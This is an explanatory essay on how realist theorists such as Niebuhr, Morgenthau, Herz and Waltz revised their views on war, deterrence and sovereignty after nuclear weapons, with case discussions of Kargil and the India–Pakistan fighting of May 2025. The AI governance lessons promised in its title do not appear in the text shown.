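# How realist international relations theory changed after nuclear weapons, and what that suggests for AI governance

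## Realist assumptions before 1945 and what nuclear weapons changed

Realism is the school of international relations that explains politics between states by power, fear and the pursuit of survival. Realists claim Thucydides, Machiavelli and Hobbes as ancestors, but the modern school took shape in the 1930s and 1940s, when its founders attacked the hope that international law and the League of Nations could prevent another world war. After the League failed, realism became much more influential. Nuclear weapons then made possible a war that no state might survive. Several leading realists concluded that they had to rethink war, morality, sovereignty and even the system of separate states, while others argued that the bomb made the old system safer. People who work on AI strategy now draw on both conclusions, so it matters what the realists of the nuclear age revised and whether they were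 right.

### The realists and their three premises

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian, applied the doctrine of original sin to politics, arguing in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) that greed and the lust for power belong to human nature. Hans Morgenthau, a German Jewish émigré who reached the United States in 1937, built a similar view into a general theory, and his *Politics among Nations* (1948) became the standard textbook. John Herz, another exile from Germany, put less weight on human wickedness and more on groups' fear of one another. All three are classical realists, who draw on human nature and history and make moral judgements. Kenneth Waltz, a younger American political scientist, left human nature out of his structural realism, which attributes the behaviour of states to the absence of a world government and the distribution of power among them.

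The historian Campbell Craig followed Niebuhr, Morgenthau and Waltz through the nuclear age in *Glimmer of a New Leviathan* (2003). Craig attributes three premises to realism, which Grieve-Carlson (2007), in *Who’s Afraid of Atomic Bombs?*, a review of the book, sets out as follows:

1. The survival of the state comes first. Whatever else a government wants, it must secure this before anything else.
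2. A balance of power, in which states prevent any one of them from dominating the rest, is the best protection for that survival.
3. Private morality does not bind foreign policy. This is the doctrine of reason of state: a government may set ordinary morality aside when the state's survival requires it.

The last premise overstates the classical realists' position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* distinguishes their position from the view that reason of state justifies anything. Morgenthau held that moral principles apply to states, but that statesmen must filter them "through the concrete circumstances of time and place". He considered prudence, the weighing of likely political consequences, the chief political virtue. Niebuhr and Morgenthau had always had moral aims, and they later objected to nuclear war on moral grounds because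 their estimate of what a war would do to those aims had changed.

### Anarchy, sovereignty and the security dilemma

In this literature, anarchy means that no authority above states can enforce rules on them. It does not mean disorder, since states under anarchy trade, sign treaties and keep many of them. Sovereignty is a government's final authority within its own territory. Anarchy follows from sovereignty because if every state is sovereign, no authority stands above them all.

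Suppose two neighboring states each have 100 tanks and neither wants a war. One adds 50 tanks as insurance against a surprise attack. Tanks can be used for attack as well as defense, and the other government cannot see the motive, so it buys 60. The first government now has more reason for alarm than when it started, although neither has planned any aggression. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, called this situation a security dilemma. One state's defensive measures make others less secure, so they arm in turn, and "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on". Herz thought the dilemma was as old as human society, and he described the plight of an "atom bomb-blessed world" as its extreme case, not as a new problem.

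Hobbes suggests why realists accepted anarchy despite this effect. He argued that individuals must submit to a sovereign to escape a war of all against all, but he did not ask the same of states, though consistency might seem to require it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's explanation is that insecurity among states need not make their citizens insecure, because people can live fairly safely at home as long as no fighting breaks out. The three premises also rest on an assumption about war. A state that puts survival first keeps armed force as its last resort, which makes sense only if fighting can sometimes save the state. Before 1945 it sometimes could. States lost wars, and a few disappeared, but most survived with their populations largely alive.

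### What the weapons could do

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei. A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light nuclei and can be far more powerful. Malik (1985), in *The Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki Nuclear Explosions*, estimated the Hiroshima bomb's yield at 15 kilotons, equal to 15,000 tons of TNT, give or take 20 per cent. The largest American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, yielded 15 megatons, a thousand times the Hiroshima estimate. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the scientists had expected 6 or 7 megatons.

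The distance at which blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful wrecks buildings out to ten times the distance, over a hundred times the area. That is enough to destroy a whole city and its suburbs rather than only its centre. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters after the Bravo test that a hydrogen bomb could take out "any city". The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* highlights this remark from an otherwise misleading press conference. Fallout added a harm that nobody could confine to the target. Bravo's fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

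Missiles then took away most of the time leaders had to reflect. Long-range missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). Detection, communication and launch procedures use up part of the half hour, and analysts cited in the Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) think a president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide.

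That deadline applies only to a government that wants to fire before the incoming warheads land. A government whose weapons would survive the attack can wait, which is why so much nuclear strategy concerns second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response whose harm to the attacker would outweigh anything it could gain. If the attacker can destroy the responding force before it launches, the threat is not credible.

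*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) sets out what such a force requires. Albert Wohlstetter was an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He disputed the widespread belief that two nuclear-armed powers would deter each other automatically, and listed six hurdles the force must clear. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms. It must survive the enemy's attack. Its commanders must be able to decide to retaliate and communicate that decision. The bombers or missiles must then reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation.

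The losses at these hurdles multiply. If half the remaining force failed at each of the five that follow peacetime operation, about 3 weapons in every 100 would do their job. Wohlstetter's example started from a claim by the journalist Richard Rovere that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter placed the ten bombers at ten separate sites, in shelters strong enough to stand anywhere outside the bomb crater. The chance of one of them surviving the attack aimed at it was still about one in a million. A state's ability to deter an enemy therefore depends on how many usable weapons it would have left after an attack, and its total number of bombs gives little idea of that.

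To help its nuclear force survive an attack, the United States spread it across silo-based missiles, submarines and bombers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026) still describes deterrence as resting on this triad. Submarines helped most with survival because an attacker could not locate them to target them. In the 1960s the staff of the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, also defined how much destructive capacity was enough. After absorbing a surprise Soviet attack, the United States should be able to destroy half of Soviet industry and 20 to 25 per cent of the population. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* traces this standard, which was officially called Assured Destruction. When both sides can meet such a standard, the result is mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

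### Why the decade from 1952 mattered more than 1945

Many theorists think the decisive change was the thermonuclear revolution, when hydrogen bombs and the missiles to deliver them arrived. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, Ivy Mike, in 1952 (Brookings, *Castle Bravo*). The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 on a rocket that could also carry a warhead across continents. American intercontinental missiles followed in 1959 and the first Polaris missile submarines in 1960, according to the Congressional Research Service (1981), which added that rivalry between the armed services had shaped this force as much as military need. The Cuban missile crisis came in 1962.

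Churchill (1955), then British prime minister, made an early case that the hydrogen bomb, rather than the atomic bomb, was the turning point. In *March 1, 1955*, a speech to the House of Commons, he said that the atomic bomb, for all its terrors, had not carried mankind "outside the scope of human control", whereas the hydrogen bomb had overturned "the entire foundation of human affairs". Crowded countries such as Britain had always been vulnerable to bombing, while the Soviet Union could rely on its enormous spaces and scattered population. Fallout and the wider range of destruction removed that advantage. Churchill also expected both sides to reach what he called saturation, when each could cripple the other even if one remained much stronger. Beyond that point, a lead in numbers no longer makes a state safer, which was a problem for anyone who judged the balance of power by comparing strengths.

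The realists' own doubts about nuclear war came well after Hiroshima. According to Grieve-Carlson, Niebuhr and Morgenthau both defended the American decision to build the hydrogen bomb, and both toyed with the idea of limited nuclear war in the 1950s. Morgenthau did not criticize those who thought a nuclear war was winnable until the early 1960s, after a series of crises between 1957 and 1962 had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to fighting one.

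Deudney, in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, points out that calls to remake the world order dominated the debate from about 1945 to 1960, and that they flourished before anyone had built a hydrogen bomb or a large arsenal. The people making them expected a nuclear war soon and reasoned from what the technology would become. Realists were slower to change their views, probably because they reason from the forces that states already have, and until 1949 only one state had any atomic bombs. Their delay therefore does not prove that the case for change was weak in 1945. *How Realists and Liberals Learned to Love the Bomb*, a survey of theory from about 1930 to 1960, finds that the bomb's effect varied greatly from one realist to the next, while liberals tended to drift towards realist positions.

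### Repair, reform or revolution

The political scientist Daniel Deudney sorts responses to nuclear weapons into three groups that differ in how much of the existing order each would change.

Supporters of repair see the bomb as the latest in a long series of weapons. They think states should adjust their strategy and forces, as they did for earlier inventions, and find ways to counter or surpass the bomb, and that war remains an instrument of policy. They may want to deter a nuclear war, but they also want large and varied arsenals with many military options, and they regard most arms control as a distraction. Deudney judges that this school has had the most influence on what nuclear states do.

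Reformers accept anarchy between states but give up on fighting a nuclear war. Their central idea is deterrence, and many also favor diplomacy and arms control because accidents, false alarms and panic could start a war that no government wanted. Deudney counts Waltz as a reformer because Waltz argued that fear of retaliation can keep the peace.

Revolution is the view that the state can no longer do its basic job of providing security, so survival depends on replacing or fundamentally changing the system of separate states. Some proponents want a world state, while others fear it would become a despotism nobody could check and look for another arrangement.

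The phrase "nuclear revolution" is misleading here, because in most academic writing it refers to a reform. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, developed the idea in the 1980s. As Craig summarised it in a 2024 interview with E-International Relations, Jervis argued that hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles make major war insane and will push large states towards stability and compromise. His thesis leaves states in place, with no authority above them. Deudney, who himself favours revolution, calls it a moderate reform. He is right about world order, although a government that truly gave up major war would behave very differently from its predecessors. Craig also described a newer group of scholars who call the nuclear revolution a myth because nuclear states still compete hard for advantage. If policymakers accept that criticism, he expects them to seek nuclear superiority over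 Russia and China. The "myth" scholars are therefore criticising Jervis's thesis, not the case for world government, and their argument leads back towards repair.

### What a revision changes, and how to test it

Realists who changed their minds revised different kinds of claims. Some revised their explanation of why states act as they do, suggesting that anarchy might no longer produce war between great powers once each could destroy the other. Some revised their policy advice, which concerns what a government should build, threaten or sign. Niebuhr did this when he stopped believing that a nuclear war could be kept limited. Others revised their moral judgement about what a state may do to survive, as Morgenthau did when he concluded that nothing could justify a thermonuclear war.

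Morgenthau thought that nuclear weapons called for a political authority larger than the nation-state, but he was not optimistic that one would develop. He was describing what was needed, not predicting world government. Waltz kept all three of Craig's premises but changed his expectation of what they would lead to.

Whether a revision of realism held up depends on three things, the simplest being whether its conclusion follows from its premises. If the state's survival comes first, and a thermonuclear war would destroy the state, then the state must not fight one. To conclude that states must also give way to a larger authority, the argument needs another premise, that rival states under anarchy will sooner or later fight an all-out war. Much of the disagreement among realists is over this premise. Niebuhr and Morgenthau accepted something close to it, while Waltz thought that fear of retaliation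 could prevent such a war indefinitely.

Some realist predictions are easy to check. Waltz wrote in 1979 that the division of the world between two superpowers was likely to last, and within about a dozen years the Soviet Union had collapsed. The absence of nuclear war is much harder to interpret. Believers in deterrence would expect it, but it could also have happened by luck in a world that deterrence had left quite dangerous. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would still be about 45 per cent.

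The remaining test is whether the revision gave decision-makers usable guidance. Assured Destruction did, because planners could use it to work out how many missiles to buy. Niebuhr's conclusion gave much less. He found security in neither nuclear weapons nor disarmament, and he doubted that a global state would come. Waltz is harder to judge because he offered his theory to explain why very different governments behave alike, and did not claim that it could produce a foreign policy. But he also recommended the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, which is advice that governments can follow and critics can check against the record.

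## Could nuclear war still serve a political purpose?

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, described war as the continuation of policy by other means. A government fights to get something from another government, and the value of what it wants limits how many lives and how much money it should give up. Clausewitz added that nobody in his senses starts a war without knowing what he intends to achieve and how he intends to fight it. A 1983 Princeton lecture in The New York Review of Books applies this rule to nuclear weapons. Against an enemy that can retaliate in kind, the attacker would lose its own cities even if it won, and no general can learn by trial and error how to fight such a war.

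Bernard Brodie, a naval historian at Yale, reached much the same view within months of Hiroshima. In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) pointed out that TNT and incendiaries could destroy a city just as thoroughly, but that the atomic bomb packed the destruction of a long war into a few days. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. If it did, even the winner would suffer more physical destruction than any defeated nation in history, and no victory would be worth that. A good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack. Brodie wrote that the American military establishment had until then existed mainly to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

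He did not think the bomb had made war impossible. A state with a monopoly of atomic weapons might be more inclined to attack, so the United States had to make sure it could always strike back. His argument applied to wars in which each side could destroy the other's cities. It left open whether states could still fight for smaller stakes, perhaps with smaller nuclear weapons, and realists spent much of the 1950s on that possibility.

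### The case for limited nuclear war

Niebuhr and Morgenthau accepted the hydrogen bomb because they thought only a balance of power would restrain the Soviet Union. Grieve-Carlson recounts that Niebuhr wanted to break the Soviet blockade of Berlin even at the risk of war, and that Morgenthau supported massive American rearmament in Europe. But Niebuhr wanted the hydrogen bomb only as a deterrent and argued that the United States should not use it first, according to Stirling's *Reinhold Niebuhr and the Nuclear Dilemma* (2020).

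The Eisenhower administration's strategy was massive retaliation, which threatened a large nuclear response even to local communist aggression. Once the Soviet Union could reply in kind, carrying out that threat would have meant destroying both countries over a local dispute. Gyamba (2026), in *How Henry A. Kissinger's Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy Moved Away*, treats the 1957 book by Kissinger, then a political scientist at Harvard, as the critical departure from this strategy. *Extracts from "Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy"*, a page-by-page digest of the book, shows how he built his case.

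He began by arguing that the Soviet Union could advance in small steps, none of which would seem worth a thermonuclear war. If the United States had prepared only for all-out war, it would give way each time and might lose its whole position. It therefore needed ways to use force in proportion to what was at stake.

Kissinger defined a limited war as one fought for specific political objectives, which tries to change the opponent's will without crushing it. It can end in a limited victory, a limited defeat or a stalemate, and it stays limited only while both sides prefer each of these outcomes to all-out war. American diplomats therefore had to make clear that the United States was not seeking unconditional surrender. The United States would also keep a well-protected retaliatory force, so that the enemy could gain nothing by widening the war.

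Kissinger thought that nuclear weapons would soon be so common in armies that a purely conventional war would be unnatural. He pictured small, self-contained units, moved by air and operating in each other's territory. With no fixed front and no need for large air bases, cities and airfields would no longer be the best targets, and very powerful bombs would have little use. He also suggested that disarmament talks could win some Soviet acceptance of a doctrine of limited war (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2010).

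A NATO exercise in June 1955 had already made this picture hard to believe. NATO estimated that 268 bombs falling on German soil would kill 1.5 to 1.7 million people and wound 3.5 million in less than three days, according to the lecture in The New York Review of Books. Germans could hardly regard that as a limited war. The strategist William Kaufmann complained in a 1958 review that Kissinger had never examined whether public attitudes at home and abroad would make the weapons politically manageable. By 1961 Kissinger had reversed himself and wanted to prepare for conventional war, keeping nuclear weapons as a last resort.

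### The escalation argument

Niebuhr's first review of Kissinger's book was favourable. In 1958, as Stirling recounts, he wrote of his horror on learning that "tactical" weapons could be as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. Part of his objection was moral, since he thought that a dozen such explosions would destroy any moral claim for Western civilisation. The other part was strategic, and Morgenthau came to share it. In Craig's account, which Grieve-Carlson summarises, both men saw that realism's own premises made a limited nuclear war unlikely to stay limited:

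1. Survival is a state's supreme interest.
2. A state that is losing a limited war fears for its survival.
3. A state that fears for its survival will escalate.

If all three are true, a limited nuclear war lasts only until one side starts to lose it.

The priority of survival supports this conclusion less than it seems to. Against an enemy with second-strike capability, an all-out attack is the surest way to destroy what the government is trying to save. A government that cared only about survival might well accept bad terms instead, as Japan did in 1945. *Can Nuclear War Stay Limited?* (Costlow, 2023), which favours preparing limited nuclear options, similarly argues that the survival instinct can produce restraint as well as desperation. Survival gives a government reason to escalate only if it believes escalating offers better odds than giving in. It might hope that the enemy will lose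 its nerve, or expect the enemy to abolish the state anyway, but neither belief follows from realism.

A limited defeat does not always threaten a state's survival. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and neither used nuclear weapons, because neither expected defeat to bring foreign troops into its capital. Kissinger's strategy depended on keeping such defeats tolerable. But he also noticed that the danger grows as one side does better, because the more the winner tries to change, the more likely the loser is to threaten all-out war. Geography also matters, because a superpower can retreat from a distant ally, but a small state being invaded cannot know where the enemy army will stop.

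Strategists disagreed about whether frightened governments would escalate. Brodie wrote in 1946 that the military had almost no useful purpose except averting war, but by 1965 he was fairly optimistic that a nuclear war could be controlled. He argued in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* that general war would most likely grow out of local conflicts, which he now thought were less likely to get out of control. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in a 1986 interview, which Costlow quotes, that a government expecting a huge war would have no reason to start with a small strike, so a small strike would show both sides that the attacker wanted the war to stay small.

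Other analysts thought leaders might lose the ability to stop. Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, and Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, emphasised that headquarters and communications were vulnerable to attack. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official, thought each side would feel pressure to fire its missiles before it lost them. Costlow replies that if the fear of all-out war restrains leaders before the first nuclear explosion, it should still restrain them afterwards. This answers Scoville well, but Ball and Blair less well, because even a frightened leader cannot restrain missile crews he has lost contact with.

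The escalation argument therefore shows that no government can count on a nuclear war staying limited, though it does not prove that a limited war is impossible. That uncertainty is enough to make such a war a very poor instrument of policy, because most things governments fight over are not worth even a 10 per cent chance of losing the country. Niebuhr and Morgenthau were right to give up the idea, although Craig's version of their reasoning is too confident about what a losing state would do.

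This conclusion leaves open whether a government should have small nuclear options in case deterrence fails. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary from 1977 to 1981, was highly sceptical that anyone could control a nuclear exchange, but he thought it irresponsible not to try. The conclusion also does not show that Niebuhr's realism had collapsed, as Craig believes it had. Stirling argues that Niebuhr never thought self-interest had to be narrow and expected statesmen to look for places where their nation's interest and the common good overlapped. Avoiding nuclear war was an obvious example.

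### Morgenthau's four paradoxes

Morgenthau (1964) argued in *The Four Paradoxes of Nuclear Strategy* that governments had entered a new period of history with the habits of the old one, and that this produced four contradictions in their actions.

The first is that states commit themselves to using force, but the fear of having to use it paralyses them. The United States had the only atomic bombs when the Soviet Union began its blockade of Berlin in 1948, and a far larger arsenal than the Soviet Union when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956. IPCS's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, a discussion of Kissinger's book from an Indian research institute, observes that this advantage did not help the United States in either case.

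States also look for a way to fight a nuclear war without its predictable consequences. One example is the "clean" hydrogen bomb, which would supposedly produce little fallout. Morgenthau called it science fiction and cited the US government's own handbook, which said that even a pure fusion bomb would create some radioactivity. Ford's *New Power Politics Counterforce* records that he was just as critical of counterforce, the strategy of aiming at the enemy's weapons instead of its cities. He thought such ideas could do real harm. In a passage from the essay reproduced in Majia's *Nuclear War and Deterrence* (2013), he warned that leaders who expect a pause between tactical and all-out nuclear war are more likely to turn a conventional war into a tactical nuclear one.

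The third paradox is that governments run an arms race and try to stop it at the same time. Morgenthau's example was the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Tests continued underground, and both superpowers went on building missiles. Morgenthau noted that arms racing was already out of date before 1914. European governments had spent heavily on their armies for forty years, but they ended up with about the same relative strength and felt much less secure.

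Morgenthau's last paradox concerns alliance policy, which he called obsolete. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary, but once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, keeping that promise could mean losing those cities. Charles de Gaulle doubted that any American president would take that risk. France tested its own bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. But Morgenthau went too far, because NATO outlasted the Soviet Union and most of its members never built nuclear weapons.

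### Herz's limit and Kahn's survivable war

Herz agreed that victory in an unlimited nuclear war could no longer secure any war aims, "whether security or any others". In *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959) he looked for a limit that states could depend on, and found it only in avoiding the first use of nuclear weapons. This limit is attractive because both sides can tell, in the middle of a war, whether anyone has exploded a nuclear weapon. A limit on the size of bombs or the kinds of target would require each side to measure explosions and guess at intentions while under attack.

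Herz did not think a promise would be enough. *Reclaiming nuclear politics?* (van Munster and Sylvest, 2014) cites his warning that a vague pledge, combined with weak conventional forces, could bring on the war it was meant to prevent. A state that cannot defend itself without nuclear weapons will have trouble persuading anyone that it would not use them. NATO believed it was in this position, so Herz's limit would have required larger armies, which NATO members did not want to pay for.

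Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, thought that people called nuclear war impossible because they found it unpleasant. In a table of "tragic but distinguishable postwar states" in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he estimated that the economy would recover in one year if 2 million Americans died, ten years if 20 million died, and a century if 160 million died. He concluded that shelters, evacuation plans and stockpiles could make an enormous difference. Kahn also expected an attacker to care more about limiting damage to itself than about hurting the defender. He thought both sides would be frightened enough after the first nuclear explosions to accept a ceasefire.

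The mathematician James Newman called Kahn's book "a moral tract on mass murder", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue*. Kahn was right, however, that a war killing 2 million people would be far less bad than one killing 160 million, and that a government should care about the difference. His recovery times are more doubtful, because they assume that a damaged society would go on working. Kissinger had argued in 1957 that the effect of losing so many cities at once was almost unpredictable. Kahn's estimates also predate 1980s research on how smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and ruin harvests. Even if his figures were correct, they would show only that a country might survive. To serve a political purpose, a nuclear war would also have to achieve something that justified the deaths.

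### Korea, Kargil and May 2025

No two nuclear states have fought a nuclear war with each other, so the historical evidence for or against these arguments is only indirect. During the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, the United States had several hundred atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had very few. American leaders did not use theirs even when Chinese armies drove American troops back down the peninsula in the winter of 1950, and they settled for a stalemate. Kissinger thought they had been too cautious, because they never properly considered whether Moscow would start an all-out war to save an ally from a limited defeat. The war shows that a nuclear power can suffer a serious military setback without treating it as a threat to its survival.

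The Kargil war of 1999 is a better test because India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons the year before. Pakistani soldiers, whom their government passed off as Kashmiri militants, occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. India retook most of the heights with infantry, artillery and air strikes, but ordered its pilots not to cross the line. Pakistan withdrew in July under American pressure. In defeat, it lost only some ridges that it had seized a few months earlier, and it did not escalate.

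The fighting of May 2025 went further. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistani-administered Kashmir and in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. The two countries then attacked each other with drones and missiles, including strikes on air bases, until a ceasefire on 10 May. Neither tried to conquer territory, so neither had much reason to fear for its survival. Both crises count against the idea that any war between nuclear states must become nuclear, but they don't show what would happen if one side faced conquest. They fit Herz's view fairly well, since the limit that held was the one against any use of nuclear weapons, while the limits on where India would strike had loosened a great deal since 1999.

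In 1965, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the stability-instability paradox. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side can credibly threaten all-out war over a small provocation, so a nuclear standoff may permit smaller wars. The Kargil war is the usual example, because the Pakistani planners seem to have expected nuclear weapons to stop India from widening it.

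But if Pakistan was relying on India's fear of escalation, the nuclear standoff was not completely stable, and the danger that it might break down protected the smaller attack. The political scientist Paul Kapur has made this argument about South Asia. The difference matters for policy because Snyder's account implies that making nuclear forces safer from attack could encourage small wars, while Kapur attributes that encouragement to the risk of nuclear war itself. The larger Indian response in 2025 suggests that this protection has weakened.

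Some scholars apply the paradox only to direct confrontations between two nuclear states. Park, in *Nuclear Opportunism*, extends it to wars such as the one in Ukraine, where one side has no nuclear weapons but has nuclear-armed supporters. The balance between Russia and NATO keeps the war from spreading across the world but allows long and brutal conventional fighting. NATO governments have sent Ukraine weapons but not armies, as one would expect from Park's argument.

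## Deterrence as a reason to keep the old assumptions

Waltz agreed with Niebuhr and Morgenthau that nobody could win an all-out nuclear war, but he thought realists had no need to look for a new international system. He expected states to go on living under anarchy and putting their own survival first. For that reason, he argued, a government would not attack a country that could destroy it in return. In his view, nuclear weapons had made the existing system safer.

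### How the bomb displaced bipolarity

Waltz did not always hold this view. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), he sorted explanations of war into three "images", which place the cause in human nature, in the internal character of states, or in the international system. He thought only the third could explain why war keeps recurring among such different peoples and governments, because nothing in the international system prevents it. According to *Saving Grace or Achilles Heel?* (MacDonald, 2018), Waltz mentioned nuclear weapons only a few times in that book. He thought they might stop some wars, but that war would continue because they left anarchy in place.

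In the 1960s Waltz began to ask why the United States and the Soviet Union had not fought each other. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979) he attributed the peace mainly to bipolarity, a distribution of power with only two great powers. When there are more, governments depend on allies they cannot control. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war, because losing that ally would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. In 1956, by contrast, the United States could refuse to support the British and French attack on Egypt without endangering itself. Waltz spent only a few pages of the book on nuclear weapons and treated them as a secondary cause of the peace.

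In 1981 Waltz still listed bipolarity first among the causes of peace, but most of his argument now concerned nuclear weapons. An essay in E-International Relations attributes this shift to experience, since Waltz had by then seen three decades pass without a major war. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, published in 1988, he found it hard to believe that bipolarity alone had kept the peace. He thought that in earlier times, one of the superpowers' crises might well have drawn them into war.

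This created a problem for his theory. Waltz had separated the structure of the system (anarchy and the number of great powers) from the "unit level" (the features of particular states), and he attributed the recurrence of war to structure. But weapons belong to particular states, which puts them at the unit level, and Waltz conceded the point: "A unit-level change has dramatically reduced a structural effect." MacDonald calls this the Achilles heel of structural realism. If one feature of states can weaken the effect of structure that much, democracy or trade might do so too.

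According to MacDonald, Waltz answered that the peace comes from deterrence, which is a relationship between states and depends on how weapons are distributed among them. That is true, but one could describe almost any feature of states as a distribution, including democracy, so his answer blurs the line he wanted to keep between the structure of the system and the features of individual states. The end of the Cold War was a further problem for the 1979 theory, because bipolarity disappeared in 1991 and the great powers still did not fight. In 2000 Waltz described nuclear weapons as perhaps the greatest unit-level change in history, while insisting that states still had to provide for their own security. He kept his premises about anarchy and survival, but his explanation of the peace now relied mostly on nuclear weapons.

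### The case for more nuclear states

Waltz (1981) gives the fullest statement of the hopeful view in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He began with how governments used to blunder into war. Britain and France drifted into the Crimean War with vague plans because they expected an easy victory. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped to win, although they thought their forces were about even. A government can take such gambles when it expects to survive defeat.

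Nuclear retaliation changes the calculation because an attacker can judge the risk without knowing which side is stronger. It only has to see that a few warheads would get through and that each could destroy a city. Retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter, because an attacker that would lose everything must be sure that retaliation will not come. Waltz added that the victim is more likely to strike back the more the attacker stands to take and the closer it comes to taking it. An attacker can therefore safely make only small gains, which are hardly worth a war.

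He also thought that deterrence removed security as a motive for conquest. Germany planned to attack France first in 1914 partly because it feared having to fight France and Russia at once. A country with a retaliatory force does not need extra territory to protect itself.

Arms races should also become pointless. The British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906 because battleships fight one another. An old missile that can survive an attack deters as well as it ever did, because missiles don't fight other missiles. Waltz cited an estimate that the best Soviet attack of the mid-1980s would leave the United States with about 6,400 warheads. A thousand warheads, roughly the load of six submarines, could destroy about 75 per cent of Soviet industrial targets.

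Waltz concluded from this that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons was better than either no spread or a rapid one. Seven states had them by 1981, counting India and Israel, and he expected the number to reach ten, twelve or eighteen eventually. For a country such as Pakistan, the alternative to nuclear weapons might be a ruinous conventional arms race with a stronger neighbour. He thought that if the United States would not guarantee such a country's security, it should not decide how the country protected itself. He expected weak states to be especially cautious, and thought a slow pace would give them time to learn.

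Waltz argued that even if deterrence failed, a few "judiciously delivered" warheads would sober everyone up and the fighting would soon stop. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critique in The National Interest, described this as a world of safety nets beneath safety nets. This prediction is the weakest part of his case, because it relies on a nuclear exchange staying controlled, which no government can count on.

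Waltz's record on South Asia is mixed. In a 2000 interview reproduced in *Rationality and Nuclear Weapons* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs), he said that India and Pakistan could no longer fight even a conventional war over Kashmir. They had fought one at Kargil the year before, and they exchanged missile and drone strikes in May 2025. His more modest 1981 claim, that nuclear states can fight only for small gains, fits both episodes.

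### Jervis and the uses of danger

Jervis gave the argument its best-known form in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). The political scientist Nina Tannenwald quotes his list of the theory's predictions in Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*, a retrospective on the book. If the theory is right, the superpowers will be at peace and crises will be rare. Neither side will press its advantages to the limit, the status quo will be fairly easy to maintain, and political outcomes will have little to do with the military balance.

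Some scholars doubted that nuclear weapons had kept the peace. John Mueller argued that the memory of the Second World War would have done so anyway. He wrote that a jump from the fiftieth floor may be more frightening than one from the fifth, but hardly anyone who enjoys life will try either. Jervis replied in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that most people in Germany and Japan had survived defeat, and many had prospered afterwards. With conventional weapons, a government can also hope for a quick victory with few losses, like Germany's in 1940. If the war goes badly, it usually has months or years in which to negotiate, whereas a nuclear war could ruin both sides within days or hours.

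Jervis therefore relied on what Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government can deter an attack on Berlin because a crisis there might slip out of everyone's control, even if nobody believes the government would deliberately start a suicidal war over the city. But this works only if the danger is real, or if leaders at least believe it is. If crises really can get out of control, and leaders keep having them, one will eventually end in war.

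Waltz wrote in 1988 that the probability of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero". Jervis was more guarded. He thought peace was the most likely result if decision-makers were sensible, but that accident or irrationality could still start a war. The theory works best if frightened leaders learn to avoid crises, and when he wrote, the superpowers had not had a severe one for over 25 years, with 1973 a doubtful exception. He did not share Waltz's confidence about new nuclear states, because a government that finds its situation intolerable may challenge a stronger enemy even when its prospects are bleak.

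### The game of chicken and the Cuban missile crisis

In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), the philosopher Bertrand Russell compared nuclear diplomacy to the game of chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses face. If neither swerves, both die. Russell thought statesmen might play this game safely a few times, but sooner or later one of them would fear losing face more than nuclear annihilation.

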